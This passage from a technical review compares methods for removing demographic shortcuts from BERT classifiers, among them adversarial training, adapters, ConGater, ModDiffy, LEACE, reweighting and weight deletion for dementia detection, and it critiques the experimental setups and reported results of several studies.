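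The model with masked weights was exactly as accurate on toxicity as the ordinary fine-tuned model, although removing a shortcut should raise accuracy on a balanced test set. Either the fine-tuned model relied on race less than we would expect from its 93.0% leakage, or masking removed enough useful information about toxicity to offset the accuracy gained by ignoring race.

The masks also had an advantage unrelated to masking. They were trained on groups of three texts, and each group combines common and rare kinds of example. If the first text in each group is drawn at random from the training set, the rare kinds (harmless tweets by Black authors and toxic tweets by white authors) make up about 62% of the texts in these groups, compared with 15% of the training set. Zhang and colleagues describe the adversarial model as having only the task loss and the adversary, so training it on the same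 rebalanced texts would have made the comparison fairer.

### Adversaries, adapters and diff subnetworks

Hauzenberger and colleagues compared adversarial training of the whole model with the same adversary applied to an adapter or a diff subnetwork. For the biographies and the hate speech data, they repeated training examples until the attribute was balanced within each label, but left the test sets in their natural proportions. Balancing makes the attribute less useful as a shortcut for predicting the label, so these are mild conditions for removing it. Masoudian and colleagues used the same two datasets and balancing step to compare ConGater with both an adversary and an adversarially trained adapter.

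Each cell below gives task accuracy and then probe accuracy, in percent. Chance for the probe is 50%. All the models are BERT-base.

| Method | Toxic tweets (masking study) | Film reviews (masking study) | Biographies (ModDiffy study) | Hate speech (ModDiffy study) | Biographies (ConGater study) | Hate speech (ConGater study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.4 / 93.0 | 87.5 / 85.5 | 84.1 / 67.2 | 82.0 / 93.0 | 84.6 / 67.3 | 81.0 / 92.9 |
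| Adversarial training | 70.2 / 67.0 | 86.8 / 80.3 | 84.2 / 56.9 | 81.9 / 84.5 | 84.0 / 60.8 | 81.0 / 84.4 |
| Adapter with an adversary | – | – | 84.6 / 60.8 | 80.5 / 65.6 | 84.2 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 75.6 |
| Masked weights | 70.4 / 59.8 | 88.0 / 72.0 | – | – | – | – |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | – | – | 84.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 66.0 | – | – |
| ModDiffy, parallel | – | – | 84.2 / 53.7 | 81.2 / 75.4 | – | – |
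| ConGater | – | – | – | – | 85.0 / 58.7 | 81.0 / 67.5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | – | – | 66.2 / 50.5 | 71.6 / 50.2 | – | – |

Apart from nullspace projection, no method lowers accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and most lower it by less than one. The methods differ much more in how well they hide the attribute.

Even that ranking changes with the dataset. On the biographies, ModDiffy trained in parallel hid gender best. On hate speech, the adapter and post-hoc ModDiffy hid dialect much better than parallel ModDiffy did, but the adapter had the lowest accuracy of the trained methods. Leakage also varied widely between runs on hate speech, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for adversarial training and 3.7 for parallel ModDiffy. Zhang and colleagues found a seven-point lead for masks over an adversary on tweets from the same collection, but that lead is less than twice either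 standard deviation, and they give no margins of error.

Model size can matter more than the choice between these methods. With BERT-Mini, a much smaller version of BERT, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 81.6% on the biographies and from 82.1% to 80.0% on hate speech. Parallel ModDiffy lost about as much. Post-hoc ModDiffy lost at most half a point, with 83.1% on the biographies and 81.6% on hate speech, possibly because a small model has little capacity to learn its task and hide an attribute at the same time, and post-hoc training starts only after the model has learned the task.

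The two studies also report different results for what should be the same baseline. On hate speech, dialect leakage from the adversarially trained adapter was 65.6% in one study and 75.6% in the other, though neither reports a standard deviation above 0.5. The adapter's middle layer was half as wide as BERT's vectors in the ModDiffy study and an eighth as wide in the ConGater study. On the biographies, where both studies used the larger size, the results were within about a point of each other. ConGater's clear lead over the adapter on hate speech may therefore be due more to the adapter's size than to the gates.

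The large accuracy losses from nullspace projection are hard to interpret. Hauzenberger and colleagues say only that they used the published code with its suggested settings. If they erased gender from pretrained BERT instead of their fine-tuned classifier, part of the 18-point loss on the biographies comes from the missing fine-tuning. When they erased age from the tweets labelled for mentions, accuracy fell to 49.8% on a task with two equally common labels, which is no better than guessing. Nullspace projection can remove many directions from the representation, whereas LEACE removes only one for an attribute with two values, so these losses are a poor guide to how much accuracy LEACE would lose.

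### Weight deletion and adapters

Among these researchers, only Sheng and colleagues compared deletion from a fine-tuned model with rival methods. They trained at α = 3, tested at α = 1/3, and plotted AUPRC against the false positive gap for their own filters and for the original Confounder Filter, ConGater and ModDiffy. The Dual Filter's difference mask did best on DementiaBank, and the layer-by-layer Extended Confounding Filter did best on the Carolinas interviews. Both outperformed ConGater and ModDiffy.

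This is encouraging for deletion because the test measures errors on a population where the correlation has changed, which is what a clinic cares about. The papers that introduced the competing methods did not test confounding shift. Performance with default settings on little data is also relevant, because a clinic may have only a few hundred transcripts and no specialist to tune an adversary.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that deletion is the better method in general. Sheng and colleagues trained the competing methods on 480 examples, many of them duplicates, which is far less data than the methods' designers intended. Masoudian and colleagues trained ConGater on between 52,000 and 295,000 examples. Hauzenberger and colleagues suspected that even their hate speech dataset of about 62,000 tweets was too small for stable results with BERT-base.

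With so little data, the default settings also mean very little training. ConGater's defaults, batches of 64 examples and 15 passes through the data, give about 120 updates on 480 examples, compared with about 69,000 on the biographies. If Sheng and colleagues kept these values, the adversary and the gates may have barely begun to learn.

Sheng and colleagues list ModDiffy cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 for the share of weights that a module may change, but don't say whether these are percentages or fractions. Percentages would fall within the original work's 1% limit, but fractions would let a module change up to 90% of BERT's weights, so it would no longer be a sparse correction.

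They also do not mention the balancing step that the papers on both competing methods used on two of their three datasets. Without it, an adversary trained at α = 3 also penalises signs of dementia, whereas the gender model behind the filters learns only from healthy speakers. A fair comparison would also prevent the adversaries from penalising signs of dementia.

The filters also had more chances to do well. Sheng and colleagues tried five strengths for each competing method, but 61 values of k for each of the Dual Filter's three masks. If each setting independently had a 5% chance of looking excellent by luck, at least one of five would look excellent 23% of the time, and at least one of 61 would do so 96% of the time. Neighbouring values of k delete mostly the same weights, so the filters' real advantage is smaller, but they still have one.

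This also weakens Sheng and colleagues' claim that deletion gives finer control. ConGater's strength can be set to any value between 0 and 1, so they could have plotted 61 ConGater settings too.

As in their other experiments, they give no rule for choosing the strength before seeing the test results, and the false positive gap depends on very few people. The plot has no margins of error and covers only one of the five values of α used elsewhere in the study.

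Finally, the two rival methods are trained to reduce leakage, but Sheng and colleagues judged them by the gap in false positive rates. That measure is reasonable if a clinic wants equal errors, but modules that do poorly on it may still have reduced leakage. Masoudian and colleagues found that gaps in true positive rates shrank only slightly on the biographies and hate speech data as ConGater hid more of the attribute. Without a probe on the filtered models, we can't tell whether deletion would also have done better on leakage.

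A clinic also could not have known in advance which filter to use, and the one that did best on the Carolinas data takes far more training than the Dual Filter.

### Reweighting, oversampling and thresholds

Deletion should also beat simpler methods that leave the network's design alone. In frequency reweighting, training gives each example the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{\text{expected frequency of group }a\text{ with label }y}{\text{observed frequency of group }a\text{ with label }y}$$

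In the usual version, the expected frequency is what it would be if group and label were unrelated. With α = 3 and equal numbers of women and men, 37.5% of the training examples are women with dementia and 12.5% are healthy women. The expected frequency of each is 25%, so women with dementia get a weight of 0.67 and healthy women get a weight of 2. The weights are reversed for men, and α is 1 in the weighted data.

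Reweighting keeps everyone in the training set, unlike leaving out examples. On DementiaBank as collected, the weights would range only from 0.88 for healthy men to 1.08 for healthy women.

In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on recordings from 2,058 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They used two models: SpeechCARE, which combines a speech transformer with a text transformer, and a version of the speech recognition model Whisper. The methods included reweighting, several kinds of oversampling, adversarial training, and separate decision thresholds for each group, but not weight deletion. They trained every model with five random seeds.

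The table gives true positive rates averaged over the three diagnoses:

| Model | Group | No correction | Frequency reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCARE | Women | 57.7% | 72.0% |
| | Men | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| | Over 80 | 46.2% | 59.4% |
| Whisper | Women | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| | Men | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| | Over 80 | 46.5% | 55.1% |

Reweighting raised the rate for every group in the table, so it did not reduce accuracy by this measure. It clearly helped people over 80, the age group with the lowest rate in both models. But it widened the gap between women and men from 0.5 to 9.9 points in SpeechCARE and from 0.2 to 4.8 in Whisper. Haghbin and colleagues say this result improved equality of opportunity, although their definition requires equal true positive rates.

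The gains may come from giving more weight to mild cognitive impairment, the rarest diagnosis, rather than from breaking a link between group and diagnosis. Reweighting does this if the expected frequency means an equal share for every combination of group and diagnosis, and it would raise the average over the three diagnoses for everyone. The gender results also depend on few people. If the test set of 412 resembles the whole dataset, it contains about 22 men with mild cognitive impairment, and misclassifying one more of them lowers the men's average by 1.5 points.

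The other methods did less well overall:

- **Oversampling.** Creating new recordings by converting one speaker's voice into another's raised SpeechCARE's rate for people over 80 only to about 50%. For Whisper, shifting recordings in time had a similar effect.
- **Group thresholds.** In Whisper, these raised the rate for people over 80 to 59.3%, more than reweighting did, but lowered it to 68.3% for people aged 46 to 65. The clinic also has to know each new patient's group.
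- **Adversarial training.** Main gaps stayed close to where they had been. The adversary did change SpeechCARE, which gave the text 45.9% of the weight in its decisions instead of 52.7%, probably because words revealed more about age and language than sound did.

These results make reweighting a strong baseline, but they provide little evidence about whether it removes a gender shortcut, because the original models already treated women and men almost equally and Haghbin and colleagues did not test what happens when the relationship between gender and diagnosis changes. The dementia experiments at α = 3 would be a better test. If reweighting removes most of the false positive gap there, a clinic has little reason to delete any weights.

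### The missing comparison

Sheng and colleagues did not compare their filters with adversarial training of the whole model, LEACE or reweighting. Later comparisons of weight deletion with adversarial training or LEACE on the same data are hard to find. Research on erasure mostly compares erasers with each other, as Simai and colleagues did in October 2026 with Obliviator, LEOPARD and nullspace projection. Akbari and colleagues also applied Obliviator to encoders that earlier methods had fine-tuned to hide an attribute, but none of those methods deleted weights.

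Results from separate studies cannot replace the missing direct comparison. Masks beat adversarial training on toxic tweets, and filters beat adapters on dementia transcripts, but masks and filters select weights differently, and even the same adapter baseline varied by ten points between two studies.

LEACE would be the easiest method to add, because it works on the representations of an existing classifier. To match the filters, a clinic could estimate the gender direction from healthy speakers only. Every method should be tested with the same number of settings, and the best setting should be chosen on the same validation data. Standard LEACE has no strength to tune, so there would at least be no risk of choosing its best strength on the test set.

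### Practical differences

The accuracy results do not clearly separate the methods, so the choice may depend on practical needs, such as being able to adjust the strength of debiasing. Deletion and ConGater both allow this, but ConGater adds up to about 6% more parameters.

In the table, "both" means task labels and attribute labels for the same people.

| Method | Labels needed | Training | Reversible | Adjustable after training | Extra cost in use | Guarantee |
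|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Filter | Task and attribute, possibly from different people | Two fine-tuning runs | Yes, with a copy of the deleted weights | Yes | None | None |
| Learned masks | Both | One run for the two masks | Only to the pretrained model | No | None | None |
| Adversarial training | Both, though attribute labels for some people may be enough | One run per value of λ | Only by keeping a second model | No | None | None |
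| ModDiffy, post-hoc | Both | Fine-tuning, then one run per module | Yes, by subtraction | On or off | None | None |
| ConGater | Both | One run | Yes, at ω = 0 | Yes, up to the trained maximum | Up to about 6% more parameters | None |
| LEACE | Attribute only | One matrix calculation after fine-tuning | Yes | Not in its standard form | One matrix multiplication, or none if folded into the head | No linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used for fitting |
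| Reweighting | Both, for every training example | One run | Only by keeping a second model | No | None | Group and label are unrelated in the weighted training data |
| Group thresholds | Both for validation, plus each new patient's group | None after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Negligible | At best, similar error rates on the validation data |
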